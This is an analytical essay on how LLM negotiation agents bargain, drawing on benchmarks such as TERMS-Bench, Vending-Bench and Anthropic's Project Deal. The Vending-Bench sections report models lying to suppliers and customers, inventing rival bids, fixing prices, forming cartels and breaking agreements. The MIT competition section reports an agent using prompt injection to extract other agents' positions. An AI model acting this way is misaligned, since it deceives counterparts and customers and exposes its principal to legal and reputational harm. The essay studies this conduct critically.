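If a buyer would have paid $600 for the camera, a sale at $460 is a poor result, but the price doesn't show why it happened. The agent may have treated any sale as a success. It may have guessed that the buyer would pay no more than $470. It may have known the buyer's limit but not how to use it. Or the owner's only instruction may have been to sell for at least $400, in which case the agent did what it was told.

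A developer can correct a wrong goal by changing the reward, and an owner can correct a vague instruction by adding a sentence. Neither change will help much if the agent's only problem is weak bargaining.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers could separate most of these explanations by making a deal impossible, telling the agent the counterpart's limit, and training a copy of the agent without any reward for closing. The table has two rows for agreement-seeking because an agent that will take any deal behaves differently from one that only places some extra value on a sale.

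| Explanation | No deal is possible | Agent learns the counterpart's limit | Training stops rewarding closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any deal will do | Breaks its own limit to close | Has no reason to ask for more | Gets better prices |
| A sale is worth something extra | Breaks its limit only for a small loss, if at all | Takes almost everything | Gets better prices |
| It misjudges the counterpart | Keeps to its limit | Takes almost everything | No change |
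| It lacks strategy | Keeps to its limit | Gains little | No change |
| Nobody asked for the maximum | Keeps to its limit, if it has one | May still settle for a quick or fair price | No change until the instruction changes |

The second column of predictions can't distinguish an agent that acts as if every sale brought a bonus from one that merely underestimated the buyer. The first agent asks for less only while the buyer's limit is unknown. Once it knows that the buyer will pay $600, it can ask for $599 and get both the sale and the money. The second agent would also ask for $599 once it knew the limit. Revealing the limit does, however, expose an agent that doesn't care about the price.

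The last column has a gap too. If the agent learned to close deals because of goal misgeneralisation, its training may never have rewarded closing itself, in which case there would be no such reward to remove.

### A counterpart with known limits

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents TERMS-Bench, comes closest to running these tests. Each agent negotiates against a program. For each negotiation, the researchers draw the program's reservation price, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). These values and the recent offers determine, with some randomness, whether the program accepts, makes a counter-offer or leaves. A language model then puts the decision into words but can't change it. Every agent faces the same scenarios, so the researchers can attribute differences in the results to the agents.

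Each model played 1,800 negotiations, split evenly between buying and selling, and a deal was possible in 1,200 of them.

The paper's main text describes giving the agents only a reservation price, but the prompt in the appendix includes more. It tells the agent to maximize its expected gain over the reservation price, to value no deal at zero, and to reject anything worse than the reservation price. It also advises the agent to concede gradually. Vague instructions therefore can't explain a poor price on this test, and a low surplus share is stronger evidence of a fault than the main text alone would suggest.

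Eleven models closed at least 97% of the negotiations where a deal was possible. Their average surplus share, counting failed negotiations as zero, ranged from 0.522 to 0.694. The researchers also tested simple programs that, with each offer, move a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to their limit.

| Agent | Deal rate | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 |
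| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.531 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 |
| Program conceding 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 |
| Program conceding 10% | 94.5% | 0.290 |
| Program conceding 1% | 92.2% | 0.273 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 |

The 30% program follows the same rule as the camera agent that came down from $600 to $448. Twelve of the 13 models beat it, so they were doing more than conceding by a fixed rule. The program that conceded 1% did even worse, so stubbornness alone was not enough to do well. Nearly all of the 1% program's deals came from accepting the counterpart's offers.

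GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, clearly wasn't seeking agreement, because it missed almost half of the available deals. In a business version of the test, where the agent buys goods for resale, it walked away from 66% of negotiations and lost money on 32.6% of the deals it made. An agent that refuses good deals and accepts bad ones is more likely to be confused than eager to agree.

### What near-zero false agreement rules out

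The 13 models reached only one false agreement in 7,800 chances, which is strong evidence against the idea that current models pursue agreement regardless of the terms. It is weaker evidence about milder preferences, because the test made false agreements easy to avoid. The counterpart never went beyond its own limit, so a false agreement could happen only if the agent broke the limit in its prompt. Whenever there was an offer to consider, the agent's input included the exact gain or loss from accepting it, so the agent could avoid false agreements just by refusing any offer that showed a loss.

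Some models did break their limits in negotiations where no deal was possible: Qwen3.6-Plus in 37 of its 600, Grok 4.20 in 27, GLM-5.1 in 24 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 11. All but one of these negotiations still ended without a deal. None of the four models broke its limit in the 1,200 negotiations where a deal was possible, so careless reading of the limit is an unlikely cause. They may have been trying to reach an agreement even though none was possible. But negotiations without a bargaining zone also give an agent more chances to make a mistake, because no early deal ends them.

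The agents seldom ended these talks themselves, though the rate varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 5.7% of its no-deal negotiations, Kimi-K2.6 in 50.7% and GPT-4o-mini in all of them. In most of the rest, the counterpart walked out. An agent that was unable to end a negotiation would therefore have had the same clean record as one that recognised the impasse. But waiting carried no penalty on this test, so continuing to negotiate wasn't a mistake.

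A preference for closing early could still affect deals inside the bargaining zone. When Doubao was the seller and made the first offer, its negotiations averaged 2.1 rounds and it took about 55% of the zone. Negotiations averaged 4.4 rounds for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.0 for GLM-5.1, and both took at least 75%. The prompt gave no reward for speed. A hidden bonus for closing would produce negotiations as short as Doubao's, but so would overestimating the risk of a walkout. The agents had no way of knowing that the counterpart could leave only after several rounds, and only if the agent's latest offer was beyond the counterpart's limit.

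### Estimating the limit and using it

To find out where the surplus was going, Zhang and colleagues computed a near-optimal strategy for bargaining with their program. It knows the program's rules but has to estimate the private values. They then measured how far each model fell short of it and split the shortfall into three parts by giving the model more information:

- *Inference* is what the model gains when it receives the best possible estimate of the counterpart's private values.
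- *Uncertainty* is the further gain when it learns the true values.
- *Control* is whatever is still missing after that.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

The parts add up to 100% of each model's shortfall. Control is negative for Claude Opus 4.7 because, once the model knew the true values, it did better than the computed strategy, which could only estimate them.

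The label "uncertainty" can mislead, because the loss doesn't seem to come from bad guesses about the counterpart. With the best estimates, Claude Opus 4.7 had the same information about the counterpart's private values as the computed strategy, yet it made up only 1% of the difference. The remaining loss came from choosing poor offers when the limit was uncertain, and it vanished when the limit was certain. Either a hidden bonus for closing or ordinary clumsiness in weighing a better price against the risk of losing the sale would produce this pattern.

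Part of the loss has a less worrying cause, since the computed strategy also used information about how the program would react to each offer. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave two models progressively more of this information. The shares below come from runs without the counterpart's messages.

| What the agent knew | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.558 | 0.201 |
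| The program's rules | 0.610 | 0.165 |
| The rules, behaviour type, urgency and stance | 0.636 | 0.145 |
| All of these and the reservation price | 0.967 | 0.182 |

GPT-5 took almost the whole bargaining zone once it knew the counterpart's limit, so it wasn't indifferent to price or reluctant to drive a hard bargain. GPT-4o-mini gained nothing even though its estimates of the private values were by then almost perfect, which makes it the clearest case here of an agent that lacks strategy.

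Better advice also helped GPT-5. The researchers had an automatic optimiser rewrite the strategy section of its prompt, using the results of practice negotiations. On 1,800 new negotiations, the score, which also gives credit for walking away when no deal is possible, rose from 0.674 to 0.776. The final version recommends an opening offer that would bring 60% to 80% of the possible gain if the counterpart accepted it. With this advice, GPT-5's deal rate fell by about seven percentage points, but it gained more from the deals it closed. It had evidently been accepting too little in some deals, and a page of text was enough to make it more selective. That suggests a gap in strategy more than a fixed goal, though clear advice can also override a tendency left by training.

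### When the counterpart's words cost money

Some simulated counterparts sound friendly when they are ready to make concessions and tough when they aren't, while others stay neutral throughout. A skilled negotiator should do better against the first kind, because their tone gives extra information. But all 13 models did worse against them, by between 0.9 percentage points of the zone for GPT-5.4 and 7.2 for GPT-5.5. The loss was larger than chance would explain for nine of the models.

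Zhang and colleagues then removed the messages and let three models bargain using only prices and actions. In the deals they closed, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each took about four percentage points more of the zone, while their deal rates hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini's improvement could have been due to chance.

These results look like the tendency to please that preference training might produce. The models estimated the counterpart about equally accurately with and without the messages, so the words seem to have changed only the offers. But a tendency to please should lead a model to give in mainly to friendly counterparts, and most models did worst with the hostile ones, which also bargained harder. Tone also apparently affects an agent less when it has a market price to refer to. When the researchers repeated the test with real Amazon products and their price histories, the loss from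 revealing language shrank for all 11 models they tried.

### Knowing what the other side wants

When a negotiation covers several terms, an agent can know the counterpart's priorities and still fail to make trades based on them. In the car negotiations that Cosentino and colleagues ran, some agents received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. By halfway through, the beliefs that informed buyers expressed in their written reasoning were more than 70% accurate. Before any offer was made, one buyer correctly noted that the seller's top three priorities were a high price, a sedan and an annual service plan.

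Accuracy of this kind is easy to achieve, because the agents could copy the list from their prompts, but it does show that they had noticed it. The prompts even explained how to use the list, advising agents to demand something in return for each concession and never to give anything away for free, yet informed sellers kept giving things away.

The opening price also had too much influence. In 123 deals for a sedan, the first price either side mentioned predicted the final price well, while the importance each side attached to price hardly mattered. Whatever its goal, an agent that anchors on the first number it sees will do well or badly depending on who names a price first.

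A template that reminded the agents to trade did not help, which suggests that they needed more than a reminder. The researchers had both sides write down what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer. Informed pairs then failed to agree in 20% of negotiations, up from 13%, and their deals were no more efficient. In one exchange, two reasonable proposals cancelled each other out. The buyer offered a larger down payment for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller responded by adding accessories and asking for the allowance to go back to $5,000.

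Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the models understand the other side but can't use that understanding to form a strategy over several turns. Their experiments with a second model, DeepSeek-R1, partly support this. Informing the seller helped the buyer again, by 0.070 on the scale from walking away to an ideal contract, but the seller's loss was small enough that it could be due to chance.

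Some of the sellers' generosity may instead have come from following the prompts. These instructed each agent to maximise its own outcome, but also included the line "Making a deal is important!" and described any deal above the agent's reservation value as better than none. From the sixteenth turn, the prompts instructed agents to converge towards a deal if an offer was on the table, and in the final round to accept any offer that was better than walking away. The experiment still supports the weak-skill explanation, because nothing in the prompt required an agent to concede a point without getting something in return. But TERMS-Bench is better evidence about the goal because its instruction is cleaner.

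The two studies also differ on sellers. Cosentino and colleagues found that sellers were more accommodating than buyers, while 12 of the 13 models on TERMS-Bench took a larger share of the zone in their deals as sellers than as buyers. If a general desire for agreement were the main cause, it should have weakened the same role in both studies.

### Willing to bargain, unwilling to accept

An agent can give value away by accepting a bad offer or by making one. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) shows how independent the two can be. Pairs of agents haggled over consumer products, with 100 negotiations for each model and condition. The agents could offer a price, accept an offer or end the talks. In some runs, each agent's prompt began with a description of its personality.

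The prompts described the disagreeable agents in terms such as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish". These words might simply make a model hostile, so the researchers also tried a neutral version that described the agent as direct, candid and sceptical of consensus. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in agreement.

| Model | No personality | Agreeable | Disagreeable | Neutral wording |
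|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |

The disagreeable agents might have stopped bargaining, so Keluskar and colleagues also recorded whether an agent ever moved from its opening offer. GPT-4o did so in 95% of runs without a personality and in 90% when it was disagreeable. The disagreeable version still made concessions almost as usual but hardly ever accepted an offer. As a control, the researchers told agents to keep making proposals and never accept. GPT-4o then moved in only 63% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never moved, although its disagreeable version had moved in 36%. Disagreeable agents therefore behaved differently from agents that simply refused to agree.

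DeepSeek V3.1's disagreeable version, by contrast, moved in 47% of runs, compared with 88% normally, so the prompt made it less willing to bargain as well as less willing to accept.

The study used older models. It also doesn't report how good the agreed prices were, so it can't show whether the agreeable agents served their principals better or worse. It does show that a few adjectives can move a model from almost never accepting to accepting most of the time, so it's hard to regard readiness to accept as a fixed goal. The neutral wording had a smaller effect in the same direction, so hostile language explains only part of the change.

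For the 12 models other than GPT-4o-mini on TERMS-Bench, the counterpart accepted the agent's offer in 68% to 81% of deals, and the agent accepted the counterpart's offer in the rest. Doubao had the highest percentage and the lowest surplus share of the 12. It seems to have lost most of its surplus by offering too much, so a rule against accepting weak offers would have helped it little.

### An experiment that would decide more

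The most informative experiment would keep the model and the counterpart the same and vary two payments separately, one for closing and one for surplus. In the camera example with an unknown limit between $400 and $600, the best price for an agent that earns s dollars per dollar of surplus and b dollars per sale is

price = 500 − (b/s)/2

for any b/s up to 200. Only the ratio matters, so doubling both payments should leave the price unchanged. If the price moves anyway, the agent is responding to the size of the numbers and not to the trade-off between them.

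Researchers can't identify a hidden preference just by telling the agent about a bonus in its prompt. Three agents might all ask for $460 when their instructions mention only surplus. The first behaves as if each sale were worth an extra $80. The second wrongly estimates that the buyer's limit lies between $400 and $520. The third asks for $460 out of habit.

| Agent | Surplus only | With a $40 bonus per sale | Surplus only, with the true range of limits |
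|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden $80 bonus | $460 | $440 | $460 |
| Wrong belief about the buyer | $460 | $440 | $500 |
| Habit | $460 | $460 | $460 |

Researchers can use the stated bonus to detect the habit and the true range to detect the wrong belief. They need both to isolate the hidden bonus, and they must also check that the agent can work out the best price when someone else's money is at stake. A model that correctly advises the owner to ask for $500, but asks for $460 when it does the selling, has shown something close to a wrong goal.

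To find where such a preference comes from, researchers would have to train models. They could start from one model and train three copies against the same program, rewarding the first for surplus, the second for closing, and the third for both. All three would then bargain under the same instruction, including in cases where no deal is possible and others where they know the counterpart's limit. If the third copy asked for less than the first, the reward for closing would be the cause. Researchers would need several training runs for each reward, since two runs with the same reward can produce different bargainers. They would also have to report how well each copy bargains when it knows the limit, because a copy trained only to close may never have learned to haggle.

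Zhang and colleagues have already built most of what this experiment needs. In the business version of their test, an agent that walks away loses 5% of the expected surplus in ordinary negotiations, loses 10% under time pressure, and gains 5% when no deal is possible. Because the payment changes with the type of negotiation, its effect can't be measured separately. Using each payment in all three types would be a small change to the program and would come close to the first half of the experiment. Microsoft's shoppers, which prepared before buying and still paid nearly all they could, would be good candidates for it.

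### What written reasoning can add

Many models write out their reasoning before they make an offer, and reading it takes much less work than training new copies. This reasoning is most useful for finding factual mistakes. If an agent wrongly writes that the buyer can't go above $470, or miscopies its own limit, that mistake is a likely cause of the poor price. Cosentino and colleagues could reject inattention as an explanation only because the agents had written down what the other side wanted.

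An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence about its goals. A sentence such as "the important thing is to reach a deal" might express a learned preference or just repeat the prompt, which contained nearly the same words in the experiments. The reasoning may also have little connection to the agent's offers. On TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini reported almost perfect estimates of the counterpart's limit but still took only 18% of the bargaining zone.

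The tone of a negotiation can mislead readers too. Zhang and colleagues illustrate GPT-5.4's accommodating style with a sale in which it came down from 55 to 34.9, thanked the buyer for staying engaged and accepted 29.72. They put its share of the surplus at about zero. But GPT-5.4's limit as the seller was 17.8 and the buyer's limit was 29.7, so by the paper's own formula GPT-5.4 received the whole surplus.

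A stronger test is to change the agent's written reasoning and see whether its offer changes. Researchers could stop the agent just before it names a price, replace "the buyer will probably stop at $470" with "the buyer can probably pay $600", and let it continue. If the agent then asks for more, its belief about the buyer was keeping the price low. If it still asks for $460, they could remove any sentence about the need to close the deal and try again. If the price stays the same after both edits, it probably doesn't depend on the written reasoning, and the researchers would have to look for its cause in the agent's behaviour over many negotiations.

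## What goes wrong when an agent is rewarded for winning?

A reward for agreement can make an agent sell too cheaply. Rewarding the agent for the price it gets removes that reason to give in, but can cause three new problems. The agent may hold out so hard that it loses good deals. It may lie or apply pressure in ways its principal would never approve. It may also leave the other side unwilling to deal with the principal again, which a score for one deal wouldn't reflect.

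### What counts as winning

How many good deals the agent loses depends on what its developer scores. Suppose again that the dealer offers $400 for the camera, that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $400 and $600, and that the agent names one final price in whole dollars. The three scores below lead the agent to different prices, though each seems to reward a good one.

| Score | Best price for the agent | Chance of a sale | Owner's expected surplus |
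|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's surplus, zero for no sale | $500 | 50% | $50 |
| Owner's surplus minus the buyer's, zero for no sale | $533 | 33.5% | $45 |
| Average price of completed sales | $599 | 0.5% | $1 |

The owner's surplus accounts for the risk of losing the buyer, so an agent scored on it does what is best for the owner. The everyday meaning of "win" is closer to doing better than the other side. Under that score, every dollar the buyer gains counts as a loss, so the agent asks for more and sells less often. The average price of completed sales leaves out lost sales, so an agent scored on it gets its best score by asking for $599, which only one buyer in 200 would pay.

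### When a refusal costs little

A proposal that the other side refuses isn't always a mistake. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, which Google DeepMind and its academic partners presented in March 2026, groups of three players traded coloured chips, each starting with ten of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00. Each player had three turns to propose a trade, which the other two could accept or refuse. The 216 human players were strangers to one another and received in cash what they gained in one of two games.

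The researchers gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of *Bayesian agents*, programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values the other players might have and removes any that the players' answers contradict. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, even if the others will probably refuse it.

The Bayesian agents usually asked for more chips than they offered, and the others often refused. The Bayesian agents still achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible gain, compared with 54% to 69% for people and GPT-4o and 42% to 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The two language models, both from 2024, traded conservatively. They sometimes offered up to five chips for one, and they gave away chips early that they could have used in better trades later.

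These percentages measure the combined gains of three players of the same type, so they don't show that an aggressive agent beats a softer one. The Bayesian agents accepted any trade that left them better off, however lopsided, which people might not do. A proposer whose offer was refused lost only one turn and learned something about the other players' values. The study therefore supports making ambitious offers when the other side can't walk out or take offence. Its authors warn that frequent refusals could be harmful where reputation matters.

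### Warmth and dominance in 180,000 negotiations

In most negotiations the other side can leave, and a large competition tested how well tough agents do under that condition. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had 278 people from more than 40 countries write prompts for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent met every other agent in its round, producing 180,098 negotiations in total. The agents negotiated over a table in the preliminary round, and over a chair, a job contract and a rental contract in the final. The researchers judged each agent on the value it claimed, the value the two sides created, the impression it left on the counterpart and the number of messages it needed.

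GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for *warmth* (friendliness and empathy) and *dominance* (assertiveness and firmness). The table shows how an agent's own result changed with each 10-point increase in these ratings. A failed negotiation counted as $0 for the furniture and as 500 out of a possible 3,500 points for the contracts.

| Negotiation | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, deals only |
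|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$1.20 | −$1.20 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chair | +$0.60 | No clear effect | +$0.60 | +$0.80 |
| Job contract | +22 points | −7 points | No clear effect | +6 points |
| Rental contract | +45 points | −18 points | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Warm agents generally got slightly worse terms in the deals they made, but they made more deals. Because between a quarter and just over a third of the negotiations failed, the extra deals more than made up for the worse terms. Dominant agents got more in some kinds of deal. The paper's main text also attributes impasses to dominance, but its regressions show no significant effect of dominance on the deal rate in any of the four negotiations. However, dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations were more likely to end without a deal.

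An extreme agent did much worse than these averages suggest. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to "secure the best deal for yourself using ruthless tactics" and that only winning mattered. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it claimed little value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value". It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and pleasing its counterparts.

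The counterparts' satisfaction depended mostly on whether they got a deal. After the chair negotiations, warm agents received higher ratings, but the effect was more than ten times smaller among completed deals than across all negotiations. The raters were AI agents, and in a separate check, ratings of this kind correlated at 0.58 with those of people who had taken part in the same negotiations. One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages to make other agents reveal their private positions. It ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction.

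The advantage of warmth may be smaller for better models. On TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini closed barely half of the possible deals, so an agent built on it could close many more. A model that already closes 99% has almost no more deals to gain and could still lose by accepting worse terms. The effects were also small, with warmth and dominance together explaining no more than about 1% of the variation in what agents earned. These effects are correlations, because people chose their own prompts and the warm ones may have been better in other respects. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, on another limit, which is that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other is cold.

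### Training for profit and honesty

Rewarding an agent for profit can make it less honest, even if nobody rewards lying. The agents that Lewis and colleagues trained had already learned to feign interest in items they didn't want. *Used Car Salesbots?* measured the change in honesty directly, using agents that bargained over groceries. For up to six rounds, the buyer and seller each sent a message and named a price. Once the buyer's price met or exceeded the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

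In some runs, one agent knew both sides' limits and the other knew only its own. GPT-5.2 then rated how honest the informed agent had been about its limit, on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant an outright lie, 1 meant a misleading but technically true statement, 2 meant withholding the truth without lying, and 4 meant being open even when it hurt the agent.

Five recent models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 without any special training. In one exchange, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller asked for $1.95 and called it a fair price, although it was 51% above the seller's limit of $1.29. The informed agents gained no visible advantage from such claims. They took only 28% to 42% of the surplus as sellers and 32% to 37% as buyers, because they conceded to opponents who didn't know their limits and opened with ambitious prices. On TERMS-Bench, by contrast, GPT-5 took almost all of the surplus when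 it knew the other side's limit, although it also knew how its opponent made decisions.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with its own share of the surplus as the reward. In the negotiations reported below, the trained agent knew both limits and its untrained counterpart didn't. The ranges come from two training methods.

| Role in training | Change in price, as a share of the bargaining zone | Change in honesty score |
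|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Down about 45% | Down 0.35 |
| Seller | Up 35% to 47% | Down by as much as 0.72 |

With one method, the seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have been better off without a deal. Some of the fall in honesty may reflect tougher offers rather than more lies, because the judge knew both limits when scoring. In a related example the paper describes, the trained and untrained agents sent almost the same bland messages and differed mainly in the prices they named.

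Training can also lead to fewer deals when both sides receive it. The researchers trained one copy of the model as both buyer and seller, bargaining against itself. Its deals shifted in the seller's favour, and it closed fewer of them. The two sides' combined gain fell by up to 14% of the bargaining zone. A developer who tests a tough new agent only against the old, softer one would miss this loss.

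### A year of selling snacks

An agent running a business has many more opportunities for misconduct than one haggling over a single item. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, setting prices, ordering stock and negotiating with suppliers. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, starts each agent with $500 and ranks models by their average final balance, so money earned by lying counts as much as money earned honestly.

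The business magazine Inc. reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,017 and Gemini 3 Pro with $5,478. Andon Labs called Opus 4.6 "highly motivated to win" and found that it had fixed prices with competitors and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, ran on earlier Claude models and had the opposite fault of being too generous.

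Later models did not improve steadily. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and showed none of the other misconduct. It also performed worse, but it had a separate handicap. At its highest effort setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had to condense its memory more than twice as often, so the result does not establish that honesty cost it money.

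Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 went back to deceptive negotiating. The model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to turn a rival into a dependent customer so it could control the rival's prices. In a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

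Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in a simulated vending contest with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements with its rivals, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Some of these broken agreements probably helped customers, because an agent that breaks a price-fixing agreement charges less.

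None of these results shows how much of the profit came from misconduct. To find out, Andon Labs could run the same model with a penalty for each lie and compare the balances. A real owner would also risk being fined for price-fixing or losing a supplier who checks the rival quote, and a simulation's final balance can miss those losses.

### What one sale leaves out

The camera agent could use the same trick as Fable 5 and invent a rival buyer. Suppose this raises the sale price from $500 to $540, so the owner gains $40. If the buyer finds out and complains publicly, the owner loses $300 in later sales. The lie then makes the owner money on average only if the chance of this happening is below 40/300, or about 13%. A score based on this sale alone counts the $40 gain but not the possible $300 loss.

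A developer could subtract the expected damage of being caught lying from the reward, but the agent would still earn more reward by lying whenever discovery was unlikely. An owner who doesn't want an agent to lie on her behalf therefore needs a rule against it, whatever the odds of getting caught. She also needs similar rules against pressure, because an agent that exploits a buyer's desperate need for cash may never face consequences.

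Tough but honest bargaining can also damage later dealings, but the experiments provide little evidence of how much. The agents in the MIT competition and in *Used Car Salesbots?* had no memory of earlier negotiations, so none could refuse to deal with another because of its past behaviour. The satisfaction ratings are only a rough substitute for that evidence, because a counterpart who resents a hard bargainer may still come back if the price is competitive.

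### How hard should an agent bargain?

One view is that an agent owes its principal the best lawful result, and that the buyer can look after their own interests. An agent that settles at $500 because this seems fair, when the buyer would have paid $590, gives away $90 that belongs to the owner without asking. The five duties that Liu took from agency law support this view, since all are owed to the principal and none to the counterpart. *Strategic Tradeoffs* also warns of exploitation, since people who learn that language models concede easily may start bargaining more aggressively with them.

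The opposing view is that fairness and the relationship are part of what most principals want. People in the chip game tended to offer one chip for one, although they were anonymous and had money at stake. When describing their strategies, they mentioned maximising profit in 112 answers and cooperation or fairness in 56. This is only moderate evidence that people value fairness for its own sake, because they may have expected others to refuse lopsided offers or found equal numbers easier to work with. In the MIT competition, people who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant after seeing their scores, even though the scoring included the counterpart's impression.

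Fairness also matters to people other than the two principals. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six models bargain with one another over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller, while GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles. If every agent takes as much as it can, people with weaker models will regularly pay more. But an agent that holds back on its own initiative gets its principal a worse deal because of a problem the principal didn't create.

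Under either view, an agent needs more information than "agree" or "win" provides. To get the best lawful result, it must know what the owner would get without a deal, whether the owner hopes to sell to this buyer again, and which lawful tactics the owner rejects. To respect the relationship, it must know how much money the owner would give up to preserve it, or it could justify any concession as goodwill. An owner could settle most of this in two sentences: "Get the highest price you can without lying or threatening, and sell to the dealer for $400 if nobody offers more. Accept up to $30 less from anyone who is likely to buy from me again."

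The two views still conflict when the owner says nothing about fairness and will never meet the buyer again. In that case, bargaining hard but honestly seems the better default. An owner who wants to be generous can easily say so, but one whose agent is generous without permission may never find out. This argument doesn't justify lying, because an owner is just as unlikely to discover a lie and may be held responsible for it.

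## What keeps an agent to its principal's goal?

An owner who wants hard but honest bargaining can start by asking for it in the prompt. If that isn't enough, she can restrict what the agent may agree to. A developer can go further and separate the choice of price from the conversation, or retrain the model.

### Asking for a harder bargain

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested such requests with real people and real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, each with $100 to spend, let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers went into the agent's prompt. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over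 $4,000, and the employees later handed over the goods.

Anthropic ran that market in parallel with three others, using the same people. In the real market and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants learned which market was real only after answering a survey about the results.

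Some participants wanted their agents to seem nice to colleagues, while others wanted them to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave aggressive instructions sold items for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. The table shows the effect of aggressive instructions on sellers' prices after Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices.

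| Change | Effect on a seller's price | Effect on a buyer's price |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive instructions | +$0.95, not significant | +$0.56, not significant |
| Opus instead of Haiku | +$2.68 | −$2.45 |

A better model helped both buyers and sellers, and the gains were large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each.

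These results leave open whether aggressive instructions help. Given Anthropic's reported uncertainty, the buyers' result is consistent with anything from a saving of about $3.30 per item to an extra cost of about $4.50, so the true saving could be larger than the one from a better model. Participants also chose their own instructions, whereas Anthropic assigned the models at random. The agents did respond to their prompts. One participant asked his agent to negotiate in the style of a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout.

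People with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen of them preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

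Anthropic then ran a more controlled market, *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and their agents bargained to get them one they would enjoy. The company re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news article, 201 employees took part, and half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, while the other half also had to see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus gained roughly 0.12.

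The small gap between the two instructions is understandable, because both kinds of agent were trying to get their own person a good book. Their main handicap was knowing too little about what that person liked. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of the 45 possible pairs of books, or about 27, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good after a five-minute chat, but attributes the market's shortfall more to missing information than to poor trading. In the earlier market, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

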